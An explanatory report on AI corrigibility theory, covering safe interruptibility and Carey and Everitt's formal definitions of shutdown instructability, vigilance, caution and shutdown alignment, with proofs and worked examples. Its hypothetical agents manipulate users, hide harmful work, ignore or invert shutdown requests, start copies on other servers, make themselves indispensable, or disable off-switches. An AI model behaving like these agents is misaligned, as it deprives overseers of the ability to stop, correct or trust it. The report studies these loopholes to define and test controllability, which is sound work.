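El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Each car earns reward for arriving quickly and loses some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close, because he fears a collision. Both cars travel faster when Adam doesn't brake, so Bob's car learns to tailgate. Adam's controls still work, but he is then too afraid to use them. According to El Mhamdi and colleagues, giving each car an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own would not prevent this, because Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's.

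The original definition also loses its benchmark here. The best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and learners that adapt to each other may never converge. "Dynamic" safe interruptibility therefore applies to each step of learning instead of the end result. It has two conditions. Some sequence θₜ tending to 1 must still let the agents try every action in every state infinitely often, and interruptions must not affect the next update:

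P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

Given the agents' present estimates, the state and the action, the distribution of their next estimates must not depend on θ. This condition still allows interruptions to make the agents visit some states more often than others. El Mhamdi and colleagues accept that, where several equilibria exist, this can push the agents towards one of them.

Agents that observe everyone's actions meet the definition if they use Q-learning and explore enough. Agents that see only their own actions fail it, even in a very simple game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and get a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions, which occur with probability θ, force the first to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second currently prefers 1 and explores at random with probability ε. When the first plays 0, it gets the reward only if the second is not interrupted,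 explores and picks 0, which has probability (1 − θ)ε/2. With ε = 0.2, that is 10 per cent without interruptions and 1 per cent when θ = 0.9. The first agent cannot see why its reward has fallen, so it learns that 0 is a bad choice.

To fix this, every agent receives a signal whenever any agent is interrupted, and deletes those steps before learning. In the remaining steps, the first agent's chance of reward is again 10 per cent. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this pruning restores dynamic safe interruptibility in general.

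The proof requires the interruption to be settled before the outcome of the step. Deleting data based on outcomes can bias what the agent learns, as *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows for whole episodes. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 1 a third of the time and otherwise leads to a state where humans always intervene. If the designer deletes every episode with an intervention, the action gives a reward of 1 every time it appears in the remaining data. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) avoids deletion by moving the interrupted agent into a simulation, where it keeps collecting reward and mistakes the simulation for the real task. This can work only while the agent can't tell the two apart.

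### What a safely interruptible agent may still do

The definition rules out an agent learning from interruptions to avoid or seek them, but it does not rule out the agent disabling its off-switch. Suppose Leike and colleagues had put the disabling button on the shortest route to the goal. An agent following the best policy for a world without interruptions would cross the button, so a safely interruptible agent would disable its off-switch in every episode.

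Recent policy writing uses "interruptibility" in a different sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites Orseau and Armstrong in support of standardised ways to stop agents and track the work those agents have delegated. However, Orseau and Armstrong's theorems assume a working override and don't show how to build one.

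The definition also does not require the human to know when to press the button. An agent that hides its work satisfies the definition if hiding earns slightly more reward on the task itself, because hiding would then be the best policy with or without interruptions.

The most serious gap concerns agents that plan. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) objects that Orseau and Armstrong's approach changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does nothing about an agent that foresees one. He adds that an advanced agent that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to keep it. Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example supports him. They prove that the policy that earns the most reward when interruptions are taken into account is not safely interruptible, and a planner that knew about the override could work out that policy without ever being interrupted. Their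 ideal agent avoids this problem only because it plans for environments that contain no override. Their theorem about that agent refutes the claim that capability alone makes an agent resist interruption, but it gives no assurance about an agent that can learn how its own controls work. Another proposal, utility indifference, tries to remove the motive to resist interruption by adjusting the agent's goals.

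Acting as if no interruption will come can also be the wrong behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. It should finish or secure its work beforehand, but a robot that acts as if it won't be interrupted has no reason to. They suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

An agent may also perform badly after it regains control. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones whose policies rely on a memory of past observations, because their sensors show only part of the traffic. While a pilot or safety system flies the drone, the memory keeps updating on manoeuvres that the policy did not choose. Collisions became more likely after the policy resumed control, even though training was over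 and the drone was no longer learning. Three designs gave the policy information about the interruption, and the best of them reduced these collisions by 74 per cent compared with a standard policy. This differs from the approach of Safe-Sarsa, which keeps interruptions out of what the agent learns.

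## Would the system shut down if a human asked?

Safe interruptibility assumes that the override works and that the human will work out when to use it. Carey and Everitt's definition, shutdown instructability, drops both assumptions. It covers whether the system would stop on request, whether the human makes the request when she should, and whether the consequences of stopping would be acceptable to her.

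### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt state their definition for a kind of causal model that they call a **shutdown problem**. The model must contain the chain

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U,

which runs from the agent's first decision to the human's request, the agent's second decision, the shutdown event and the human's utility. Each arrow may stand for a longer path. For instance, the first decision might affect the request through what the human reads on a screen. The model may also contain other variables and arrows, so the first decision can affect S directly as well as through the request.

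The two decisions have no formulas until someone chooses a policy. Once a policy is chosen, the model is an ordinary structural causal model and do(H=0) has its usual meaning. The request has a formula even without a policy, and it describes how this particular human behaves. The model doesn't require her to behave sensibly, whereas the earlier off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a human who was rational apart from random error.

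There is only one request, with two possible values. Carey and Everitt think solving this restricted case is probably the key to solving the general one, since a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction. They also treat a long run as a series of such problems, one for each moment when the system could stop. In each problem, D₂ is the decision at that moment and D₁ stands for all earlier decisions.

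Because the model separates D₂ from S, it can represent a failure to stop that results from the first decision. Suppose an agent starts a copy of itself on another server at D₁, before any shutdown request, and then complies at D₂ when the human asks it to shut down. The copy keeps running, so S=1 because of the mistake at D₁, even though the decision at D₂ was right.

Carey and Everitt define obedience in terms of S, so it is a property of the agent, switch and surroundings together, and a broken shutdown button violates it. Their definition therefore covers two of the demands of Soares and colleagues, that an agent keep its off-switch working and that its subagents accept shutdown too.

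### The chatbot example

In Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, the first decision is whether to manipulate the user (M=1) or not (M=0). The user either values the conversation (L=1) or would be better off without it (L=0), each with probability 1/2. The chatbot's second decision, O, is whether to continue (O=1) or stop (O=0). The other variables follow from these:

H = M ⊕ L,  S = O,  U = S(2L − 1).

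The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or". Without manipulation, H = L, so the user asks for shutdown exactly when the conversation is bad for her. With manipulation, H = 1 − L, so she asks for shutdown exactly when the conversation is good for her. Continuing is worth +1 if she values the conversation and −1 if she doesn't, and shutdown is worth 0.

The policy "respect-obey" sets M=0 and O=H. The chatbot then continues only if the user values the conversation, so

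E[U] = 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2.

The table compares this policy with three others. Carey and Everitt discuss the last one under the name "manipulate-invert", and this report adds the other two.

| Policy | If the conversation is bad for her | If the conversation is good for her | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | she asks, chatbot stops: 0 | she doesn't ask, chatbot continues: +1 | 1/2 |
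| Respect and ignore requests | she asks, chatbot continues: −1 | she doesn't ask, chatbot continues: +1 | 0 |
| Manipulate and obey | she doesn't ask, chatbot continues: −1 | she asks, chatbot stops: 0 | −1/2 |
| Manipulate and invert requests | she doesn't ask, chatbot stops: 0 | she asks, chatbot continues: +1 | 1/2 |

Carey and Everitt call a policy **beneficial** if E[U] ≥ 0, where 0 is the utility the human regards as neutral. Three of the four policies are beneficial, including one that ignores every request and one that does the opposite of what the user asks. A policy can therefore be beneficial even if the user is not in control. Carey and Everitt instead define control by three separate conditions and prove that any policy meeting all three is beneficial.

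### Obedience: the agent must not ignore a request

Obedience requires P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, which rules out a chatbot that opens a new window when the user asks it to stop. Ignoring requests has an expected utility of 0 in the table only because the utility lost in an unwelcome conversation equals the utility gained in a welcome one. If an unwelcome conversation had a utility of −3, the expected utility would be −1.

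The condition applies to every case the policy can lead to, including those where the human would not have asked. Manipulate-invert stops exactly when stopping is best for the user, but it always continues under do(H=0), so it is disobedient. An agent that stopped only for requests it judged sensible would also fail, even if its judgement was good.

Carey and Everitt assume for simplicity that policies are deterministic. A language model could satisfy the condition only approximately, just as it could not be guaranteed to reach one of Gunter and colleagues' safe states.

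### Vigilance: the human must ask when she should

Obedience does not help a person who never makes the request. The second condition therefore concerns the human. Write i for the values of the variables that directly influence her request, which Carey and Everitt treat as the information available to her. She is vigilant if

E[U | i] < E[U | do(S=0), i]  ⟹  H = 0.

The left side of the inequality is her expected utility under the agent's actual policy. The right side is her expected utility if the system is forced to shut down. The condition requires her to ask for shutdown whenever it would give her higher expected utility. A policy **ensures vigilance** if she meets this condition with probability 1.

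The condition rules out the chatbot that manipulates the user and obeys her. When the conversation is bad for her, continuing is worth −1 and stopping is worth 0, but the manipulation has kept her from asking it to stop. Manipulate-invert fails only by disobeying. It passes this condition because it stops when she doesn't ask, so E[U | i] is no lower than the value of shutdown and she had no need to ask.

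A vigilant human may ask for shutdown more often than necessary. For example, a human who always asks is vigilant no matter how little she knows. Carey and Everitt point out that a human who has information about what the agent will do can make fewer requests and still be vigilant.

The formula uses the correct expectations given the agent's policy, which may differ from what the human believes. If an agent reports that every task is going well no matter what happens, its reports carry no information and don't change these expectations. A human who believes the reports and lets a harmful run continue is not vigilant, so the agent has failed to ensure vigilance. The agent also fails if it scares her out of a warranted request with a threat.

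However, the formula uses only the information the human has, not what the agent could have told her. Suppose a harmful task in the earlier four-policy illustration has a value of −3 instead of −10. When the agent hides its work, letting it continue is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2 on average, which is better than shutdown, so the human counts as vigilant even though she never asks the agent to stop. If the agent had shown its work, she would have stopped the harmful tasks and received 0.8 on average. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot deceive people or withhold information to avoid shutdown. Their formula guarantees less, because it permits concealment as long as letting the agent run is still better for the human on average than shutting it down.

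In other ways, vigilance is a demanding requirement. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem only forbids an agent to *try* to prevent requests, and his discussion covers only cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. An agent that stayed silent while its operator overlooked a danger might not be trying to prevent a request, but it would still fail to ensure vigilance if she therefore made no request when one was warranted.

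### Caution: the agent must not become indispensable

An agent can meet the first two conditions and still escape shutdown by making it more harmful than leaving the agent running. Suppose a company lets an agent run its payroll, and the agent rebuilds the system so that nobody else can operate it. The service is poor and leaves the company 5 worse off than if it had never used the agent, but shutting the agent down would leave it 20 worse off. A vigilant manager will therefore accept the loss of 5 and not request shutdown, even though the agent would obey if she did.

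Carey and Everitt close this loophole by requiring that the policy be cautious:

E[U | do(S=0)] ≥ 0.

The payroll agent fails because the left side is −20. Of the three conditions, only caution depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If zero is the human's position without the agent, caution means she can always return to a position at least as good, on average.

Caution is judged on average, so an agent that makes shutdown worth +1 in nine cases out of ten and −9 in the tenth still counts as cautious, because the expected value is exactly 0. In the tenth case, the human may still find shutdown too harmful to choose.

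### The strong and weak versions

A policy is **shutdown instructable** if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. Gunter and colleagues call this definition "stronger and more nuanced" than their own. It excludes an agent that improperly influences the decision to shut it down, even if the agent later shuts down.

In the weak version, on-distribution obedience, P(S≠0, H=0) = 0, replaces obedience.

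The strong version implies the weak one. If the human asked in some run and the system continued, forcing the request in that run would change nothing. The system would therefore also continue under do(H=0), and the policy would not be obedient.

The reverse does not hold. The agent that hides its work and ignores any shutdown request is a counterexample. The harmful task again lowers the human's utility by 3. She is vigilant even though she never asks for shutdown, so the policy ensures vigilance. It is also cautious, because shutdown does not lower her utility. Since she never makes a request, no history contains an ignored one. The policy is therefore weakly shutdown instructable, although the agent would refuse the first request it received.

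### Why a shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial

The proof sorts the situations in which the human might find herself into two groups, according to whether she should ask for shutdown.

1. Let A be the set of situations i that occur with positive probability and in which E[U | i] < E[U | do(S=0), i].
2. In every situation in A, the human asks for shutdown, because she is vigilant. The policy is obedient, so the system would stop if something set the request to "shut down". The request already has that value, so the system does in fact stop.
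3. It follows that in A the human gets exactly the utility of shutdown, E[U | i] = E[U | do(S=0), i].
4. Outside A, she expects at least the utility of shutdown, because of the way step 1 defines A.
5. Weighting each situation by its probability and adding them up gives E[U] ≥ E[U | do(S=0)]. This step relies on the order of events. The human's situation comes before the shutdown, so forcing a shutdown does not change how probable each situation is.
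6. Caution makes the right side at least 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

Steps 1 and 3 contradict each other unless A is empty, because the human's utility in A is less than that of shutdown by step 1 and equal to it by step 3. So when an obedient agent deals with a vigilant human, the human would never do better if something else forced the system to stop, because her own request has already stopped it wherever that was needed.

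The second step uses obedience only where the human actually asks the system to shut down. On-distribution obedience is enough for that, so the same argument shows that weakly shutdown-instructable policies are beneficial. The stronger condition matters instead for whether the human would stay in control if her wishes changed.

The theorem guarantees the human a minimum average utility, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent is useful. An agent that quits at once is shutdown instructable if quitting is harmless, and it gives her a utility of exactly 0. The theorem also doesn't guarantee the minimum in each run. The agent that hides its work and obeys is shutdown instructable when a harmful task lowers her utility by 3, and she still loses that amount in one run in five.

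### What exactly is counterfactual

In Judea Pearl's strict terminology, obedience and caution are both interventional, and each concerns a single world. Obedience involves an intervention on the request, while caution involves one on the shutdown event.

The comparison in the formula for vigilance includes an intervention, do(S=0), but the requirement applies only to situations that occur under the policy. It doesn't matter whether the human would have been vigilant in a situation that never arises.

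Carey and Everitt's later theorems also use a condition that is counterfactual in Pearl's strict sense. They consider changes in what the human wants, together with changes in how she behaves as a result. Let ε be one draw of all the chance factors in the model, so that ε and the policy together determine everything that happens in a run. Let C(ε) be 0 if the human is vigilant in that run and 1 if she is not, and let C′(ε) be the same indicator after the change. The change is **vigilance-preserving** if

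C(ε) = 0  ⟹  C′(ε) = 0.

The same ε appears on both sides, so the condition compares what happened in a single case with what would have happened in that case had the human been different.

For example, a user who enjoys every conversation with a chatbot and never asks it to stop is vigilant. If the conversations change so that they harm her and she still doesn't ask it to stop, she is no longer vigilant, because she fails to make a warranted request. The change therefore does not preserve vigilance. It would preserve vigilance if she also started asking for shutdown.

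Ordinary statistics may be unable to settle whether a change preserves vigilance. Suppose a human is vigilant in half of all cases before a change and in half of them after it. The change preserves vigilance only if these are the same cases, and nobody can run the same case with and without the change to find out. This problem does not arise if the policy before the change already ensures vigilance. The human was then vigilant in every case that can occur, so the change preserves vigilance exactly when she is still vigilant with probability 1 afterwards, which depends only on what happens after the change.

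### Manipulation that the definition allows

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown-instructable agent can still manipulate people. It can influence a person's mood, preferences, or instructions about anything other than shutdown, provided it does enough good at the same time. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating a human into giving it more computing power. Letting that agent continue is better than stopping it, so a vigilant human has no reason to ask for shutdown. An agent could even manipulate someone into being vigilant, as long as its other actions made up for the harm.

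This follows because vigilance compares everything the agent does with shutdown, and a person cannot use a shutdown request to reject the manipulation while keeping the cure. Soares and colleagues' ban on manipulation has no such exception for agents that do enough good.

### Whose utility, and who knows it?

The definitions of vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt therefore call the two concepts "value-laden" and regard this as a serious obstacle to applying them directly. A designer who could write down U could build an agent that maximised it, and shutdown requests would then be much less useful. Corrigibility was also meant to protect people from mistakes in the utility function, so a method that needs the correct function as an input is unsatisfactory.

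Carey and Everitt suggest ways to approximate the two conditions, vigilance and caution, without full knowledge of anyone's values. For vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the human, or designers could train the agent to explain a plan's consequences to her. For caution, designers could favour actions whose effects are small or reversible. They expect some of these methods to fall short, since ensuring vigilance with probability 1 is a strict requirement.

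Obedience does not refer to anyone's values, although it requires the agent to understand what counts as shutting down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to turn any goal into one that accepts updates, divides the three conditions along this line. Its method addresses obedience and leaves vigilance and caution to the designer's original goal. But that goal may be wrong, which is one of the main reasons people would want to stop an agent.

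### Behaviour instead of intentions

Shutdown instructability does not depend on an agent's intentions, so misleading an operator by accident counts the same as doing it deliberately. An agent that tries to deceive someone too alert to be fooled can still satisfy the definition, even though the attempt would be a good reason to distrust it with someone less alert.

Carey and Everitt accept that a definition based on intent has some intuitive appeal, but such a definition would first need a formal account of intent. A behavioural definition can be tested without access to the agent's internals. It also doesn't assume that the agent has a particular design, such as one that maximises a utility function, so it can apply to a language model as well as to an idealised planner.

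The argument is most convincing for obedience, which a tester can examine by making requests and watching what happens. For vigilance and caution, the tester would also have to know how good or bad each outcome was for the human, which can't be learned from either the agent's behaviour or its internals.

### One agent, different humans

Carey and Everitt stress that an agent is shutdown instructable only relative to a particular human and a particular interaction. Suppose again that a harmful task lowers utility by 10, and consider the agent that hides its work but would obey any request. This agent fails to ensure vigilance with the trusting human of the original illustration. If a more suspicious human asks for shutdown whenever she cannot see the work, the same agent stops every time, causes no harm and is shutdown instructable.

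Vigilance depends on the rule the human uses to decide when to ask for shutdown, so a developer who tested an agent with trained operators could draw no firm conclusion about how it would fare with the general public. Vigilance also requires someone to supervise the agent constantly, which Carey and Everitt concede may be impractical. Obedience transfers more easily to new users, because the intervention do(H=0) makes the human request shutdown regardless of that rule.

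## Is a system that judges for itself when to stop still under human control?

A person who is asleep, or who cannot read as fast as a system acts, will miss moments when she should stop it. Obedience does not help then, because she never asks the system to stop. Carey and Everitt therefore define a second property, "shutdown alignment", for systems that decide for themselves when to stop. A shutdown-aligned system stops whenever stopping is better for the human in expectation, whether or not she asks.

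### Stopping without a request

Write i again for the information available to the human when she could make a request. A policy is **shutdown aligned** if, for every i that occurs with positive probability,

E[U | i] < E[U | do(S=0), i]  ⟹  P(S=0 | i) = 1.

The formula for alignment is the same as the one for vigilance, except that its ending requires the system to shut down instead of requiring the human to ask for shutdown. An aligned system may stop more often than it needs to, just as a vigilant human may ask too often.

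The condition has a simpler form. If the system is certain to stop in situation i, then forcing it to stop changes nothing, so the two expected utilities are equal and the inequality on the left is false. A policy is therefore aligned exactly when

E[U | i] ≥ E[U | do(S=0), i] for every i that occurs.

In other words, the human never meets a situation in which, on her information, a forced shutdown would serve her better.

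Suppose we add a fifth agent to the earlier four-policy illustration, where one task in five is harmful. This agent hides its work and would ignore any request, but it recognises harmful tasks and quits them on its own. Its appeal is that the human gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 on average, as much as she gets from the agent that shows its work and obeys, without having to look at anything.

Carey and Everitt connect the idea with proposals for "fiduciary" AI and for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls aligned sovereigns. Such systems would act on their overseer's values without necessarily waiting for instructions. Carey and Everitt expect that in real applications, an aligned system would infer those values from earlier interactions or other data.

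An aligned policy that is also cautious is beneficial. Averaging the simpler form of the condition over all the situations that occur gives E[U] ≥ E[U | do(S=0)]. Because the policy is cautious, the right side is at least 0. The proof does not use the human's requests.

The definition is more lenient than its name suggests, because i is what the *human* knows. If she loses 3 from a harmful task instead of 10, then given what she knows, an agent that hides its work and never stops is still better than shutdown. The agent therefore counts as aligned even if it can tell exactly which tasks are harmful and finishes them anyway.

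Every shutdown-instructable policy is also shutdown aligned, since a vigilant human asks the system to stop whenever stopping is better, and an obedient system then stops. The converse is false. The chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks is not shutdown instructable, but it is shutdown aligned because it stops exactly when the conversation is bad for her.

### When an aligned agent has to take instructions

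In some circumstances the only way to be aligned is to let the human give an accurate instruction and then follow it. Carey and Everitt state this as their Theorem 10. A shutdown-aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable if four conditions hold:

1. The agent does not shut down in every case.
2. Its second decision, D₂, determines whether the system shuts down.
3. It is uncertain about the human's values.
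4. It is cautious.

Weak instructability requires vigilance, caution and obedience to the requests that actually come. An aligned policy ensures vigilance because the human never fails to ask for shutdown when they ought to. The fourth condition ensures caution, so the theorem only needs to establish that an aligned agent won't ignore a request it receives.

The third condition is the main reason the agent stops when asked. As Carey and Everitt describe it, if the human asks for shutdown or isn't vigilant, it must be possible that she would prefer shutdown. An agent that ignored a request would therefore sometimes continue when stopping was better. An aligned agent can't do that, so it has to stop. The off-switch game, an earlier model of the same problem, relies on similar reasoning.

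The manipulative chatbot is certain that a user it has manipulated asks for shutdown only when the conversation is good for her. When she asks, there is no chance that stopping is better, so the chatbot can ignore her and remain aligned.

The second condition excludes systems that keep running after the agent has decided to stop. For example, an agent might leave a copy of itself on another server that quits if its work turns harmful and otherwise continues. The system as a whole is aligned, but if the human asks for shutdown in the middle of good work, the copy keeps running after the agent stops.

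Without caution, the conclusion fails by definition. The payroll agent from the previous section harms its company while it runs but would do more harm by stopping. The agent is aligned because stopping is never the better option, but the company has no acceptable way to get rid of it.

The first condition excludes agents that always stop. Such an agent is aligned whatever the human wants, and its behaviour does not depend on her instructions. The theorem would still hold without this condition, because an agent that always stops never ignores a request, and if it is cautious it is already weakly instructable.

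The formula that Carey and Everitt print for the third condition is stronger than their description of it. It requires some chance that the human would do better under a forced shutdown than under the agent's actual policy, and an aligned policy leaves no such chance. An aligned policy could therefore satisfy the formula as printed only if the human never asked for shutdown, so the theorem would not cover how the agent responds to requests. The argument above instead compares stopping with continuing when the request arrives, which seems to be what they intended.

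Even on that reading, the theorem yields only the weak property, which covers requests that occur. An aligned agent may still be disposed to refuse a request that nobody has yet had reason to make.

### If the human wanted something else

One way to test whether a person controls a system is to ask what would happen if she changed her mind. Alexander Turner called this property **non-obstruction** in 2020 and suggested that it was an underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems. In a comment on his proposal, Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt stated both suggestions precisely enough to prove or refute them.

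Their version starts from a comparison with shutdown. A policy **weakly outperforms shutdown** if

E[U] ≥ E[U | do(S=0)],

so that the human does at least as well, on average, as she would if something forced the system to stop. The comparison has to be "at least as well". An agent that always stops gives her exactly the utility of shutdown, and a strict inequality would count it as an obstruction although it obeys every request.

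Next, Carey and Everitt consider changes to the human. Each change replaces both her utility function and the rule by which she makes requests, because a person who starts to dislike a chatbot will probably also start asking it to stop. The agent's policy stays the same, so the agent can respond to her new wishes only through what it observes. A policy is **non-obstructive** with respect to a list of such changes if it weakly outperforms shutdown after every one of them.

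Turner originally compared switching an AI on with leaving it off, which can give a different result for agents that make themselves indispensable. The company with the payroll agent is better off letting it run than stopping it, so the agent passes Carey and Everitt's test under the company's present wishes. It fails Turner's test because the company would have been better off if it had never switched the agent on.

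### Why non-obstruction requires obedience and vigilance

Carey and Everitt prove (Theorem 14) that a policy never obstructs the human under any vigilance-preserving change if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. A vigilance-preserving change is one that leaves the human vigilant in every case where she was vigilant before.

The argument from obedience and vigilance to non-obstruction has three steps.

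1. The policy ensured vigilance before the change, and the change preserves vigilance, so the human is still vigilant with probability 1.
2. The policy is still obedient. Her utility comes after the shutdown event in the causal order, so changing it cannot affect whether the system stops. Changing how she makes requests has no effect either, because do(H=0) overrides whatever rule she uses. P(S=0 | do(H=0)) is therefore 1, as it was before. (The printed proof ends this line with 0, an evident slip.)
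3. An obedient policy that ensures vigilance gives the human at least the utility of shutdown, by the same averaging argument that shows shutdown-instructable policies to be beneficial.

For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take a policy that lacks one of the two properties and construct a change that exposes it.

Suppose first that vigilance sometimes lapses, so that in some situation the human ought to ask for shutdown but doesn't, and the system may carry on. The constructed change doesn't alter her behaviour, but it makes carrying on in such situations much worse for her. Her vigilance is unchanged, because she already ought to have asked in those situations and nothing changes elsewhere. The utility of a forced shutdown also stays the same, so if the new loss is large enough, the policy does worse than shutdown.

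For example, an agent might frighten its user out of making a warranted request to stop on one task in ten. If she loses 1 on that task and gains 1 on each of the other nine, she averages 0.8 per task, compared with 0 if she shuts the agent down. If she lost 20 on that task instead of 1, her average would be (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1.

Suppose instead that the policy ensures vigilance but is disobedient, so that in some situation the system might continue if the human asked it to stop. The constructed change makes her ask in that situation and makes every ignored request very harmful to her. Take the agent that hides its work and would ignore any request, in the version where a harmful task gives her −3. The trusting human never asks it to stop and gets 0.2 on average. If she becomes suspicious enough to ask whenever the agent hides its work, and an ignored request gives her −10, she gets −10 from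 this agent, against 0 from shutdown. An agent that hid its work but obeyed would stop and give her 0, which is enough to pass.

The theorem only partly confirms Dennis's suggestion. Obedience and vigilance are the only way to achieve non-obstruction under these changes, but non-obstruction doesn't require caution, which is also part of shutdown instructability. The payroll agent obeys its manager and doesn't interfere with her judgement, so it remains non-obstructive after every vigilance-preserving change, however badly the company would fare without it.

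Carey and Everitt also use the theorem to defend the strictness of their definition. If vigilance lapses even once, or the agent has a disposition to disobey that ordinary use would never reveal, then for some wishes the human might have, she suffers because she cannot control the agent.

That defence depends on admitting *all* vigilance-preserving changes. The proof relies on a change that makes failure in one situation, however rare, as harmful as necessary. If an agent would ignore a request in one run in a million and otherwise gives its user 1 unit of value per run, ignoring the request has to do her about a million units of harm before shutdown is better. Someone who thinks human wishes vary less than this could accept an agent that fails only in such cases. Turner's version allows for that because it applies to a chosen set of goals. He also held that an AI could be non-obstructive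 without letting anyone correct it, for instance by leaving people better able to pursue whatever they wanted. Whether non-obstruction requires obedience therefore depends on which changes the test includes.

### The chatbot that inverts requests

An aligned policy already ensures vigilance, so by Theorem 14 it can obstruct the human under these changes only if it is disobedient. Carey and Everitt prove in Proposition 15 that some aligned policies do obstruct her. Their example is the chatbot that manipulates its user and inverts her requests.

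Judged by her original values, the chatbot serves her as well as an honest and obedient one would, because doing the opposite of what she asks cancels the effect of the manipulation.

We can instead assume that she no longer cares whether the conversation is good and only wants the chatbot to do as she says. She still makes requests by the same rule. The chatbot scores +1 when it does what she asks and −1 when it does not, with "no request" counted as an instruction to continue. This scoring reproduces Carey and Everitt's results.

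| Conversation, by her original values | Her request | What the chatbot does | Original utility | Utility if she wants obedience | Same, with a forced shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad for her | none | stops | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Good for her | shut down | continues | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | | | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |

The chatbot disobeys her every time and scores −1. A forced shutdown would give her what she asked for half the time, for an average of 0, so the chatbot does worse than shutdown and obstructs her.

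The change preserves vigilance. In the second row, a forced shutdown would be better for her, and she asks for one. In the first row, it would make no difference, since the chatbot stops anyway.

Under the same change, the chatbot that neither manipulates nor disobeys scores +1, compared with the same 0 for shutdown. Both chatbots were aligned and earned the same utility under her original values. Their scores now differ because one treats her request as an instruction, while the other treats it as evidence about whether she is enjoying herself. Once the request no longer provides that evidence, the second chatbot has no way to learn what she wants.

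A defender of alignment could point out that a better system might notice the change and revise its policy if something other than the request revealed what had happened. But people often want to stop a system because it has misunderstood them, and a system that interprets every request through its existing beliefs about their values will misread the request meant to correct those beliefs.

### Autonomy and supervision

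Carey and Everitt conclude that alignment needs less human oversight, while instructability better preserves human autonomy. They concede that alignment might guarantee non-obstruction under some narrower range of changes. Instructability would also guarantee it under those changes, because every instructable policy is aligned. Instructability's guarantee therefore covers a wider range of changes.

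Some aligned agents still serve people better than some instructable ones. Imagine a chatbot that doesn't manipulate its user, ignores her requests, and stops when it can tell from her tone that she doesn't value the conversation. If she becomes distracted and never asks for anything, this chatbot still earns her 1/2. The obedient chatbot carries on through good and bad conversations alike and earns her 0. Her becoming distracted is a change that does not preserve vigilance, so Theorem 14 does not protect her against it. The attentive chatbot fails when she is plainly enjoying herself but has a train to catch, because it will keep talking even if she asks it to stop.

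The argument for autonomy holds even for a system that knows the human's values perfectly. Instructions would be much less useful to such a system in ordinary operation, but Carey and Everitt note that instructability could still help with non-obstruction, since the human's values might have been different. They add that controllable systems make it easier to hold designers and users legally and morally accountable for what the systems do.

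Control also has drawbacks, because users may make unreasonable or harmful requests. Carey and Everitt accept that designers must sometimes limit users' control for this reason. A sudden request to switch off a system that runs an electricity network could be one such request, and an aligned system would have grounds to refuse it, while an obedient one would not.

Apart from such cases, a designer doesn't have to choose between the two properties. A chatbot could stop whenever its user asks and whenever her tone shows that the conversation is bad for her. It would be obedient and aligned, so it would be non-obstructive under every vigilance-preserving change, and the distracted user would still get 1/2. It might stop too often, and she would lose some good conversations, but that isn't a failure under either definition. She would need to supervise it only for the cases it misjudges, although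 she couldn't know in advance which those were.

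## When do the two kinds of definition give different verdicts?

The definitions disagree even on the four policies from the opening illustration. One task in five is harmful, and the human loses 10 if the agent finishes it. The agent can show its work, hide it or quit. Suppose also that the machine switches off once its task is over, so that we can apply the test of eventual shutdown. S still records whether the agent shut down instead of finishing.

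| Policy | On-distribution obedience | Eventual shutdown | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show and obey | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0.8 |
| Hide and ignore any request | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** | pass | −1.2 |
| Hide and obey any request | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | −1.2 |
| Quit at once | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 |

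No agent fails either of the history-based tests, on-distribution obedience and eventual shutdown. The agent that would ignore any request never receives one, so no history contains an ignored request, and every run ends with the machine off. Both hiding agents fail on vigilance because the human doesn't ask them to shut down, even though, given what she knows, letting them continue is worth −1.2 and shutdown is worth 0. Every agent passes on caution because shutdown is always worth 0 to her.

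If a harmful task had a penalty of 3 instead of 10, both hiding agents would also pass the vigilance test, and obedience would be the only column with a failure.

### Two agents with identical histories

P^π(h) is the probability of the complete history h under policy π. Any definition based on the distribution of histories is a rule F that takes these probabilities and returns "pass" or "fail". The two hiding agents have the same probabilities, so F must return the same answer for both. This is true of any such F, whether it counts shutdowns, averages utilities or measures delays.

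Obedience distinguishes the agent that ignores requests from the agent that obeys them. If something sets the request to "shut down", the first stops with probability 0 and the second with probability 1.

A history-based rule can still reject both agents. A rule that allows no more than one run in a hundred to complete a harmful task would do so, and sensibly, since the human loses 1.2 on average with either agent. But no history-based rule can reject the agent that ignores requests and accept the one that obeys them. This difference between the agents starts to matter if the human learns from somebody else that a fifth of the hidden tasks are harmful, because she then asks for shutdown and only the obedient agent stops.

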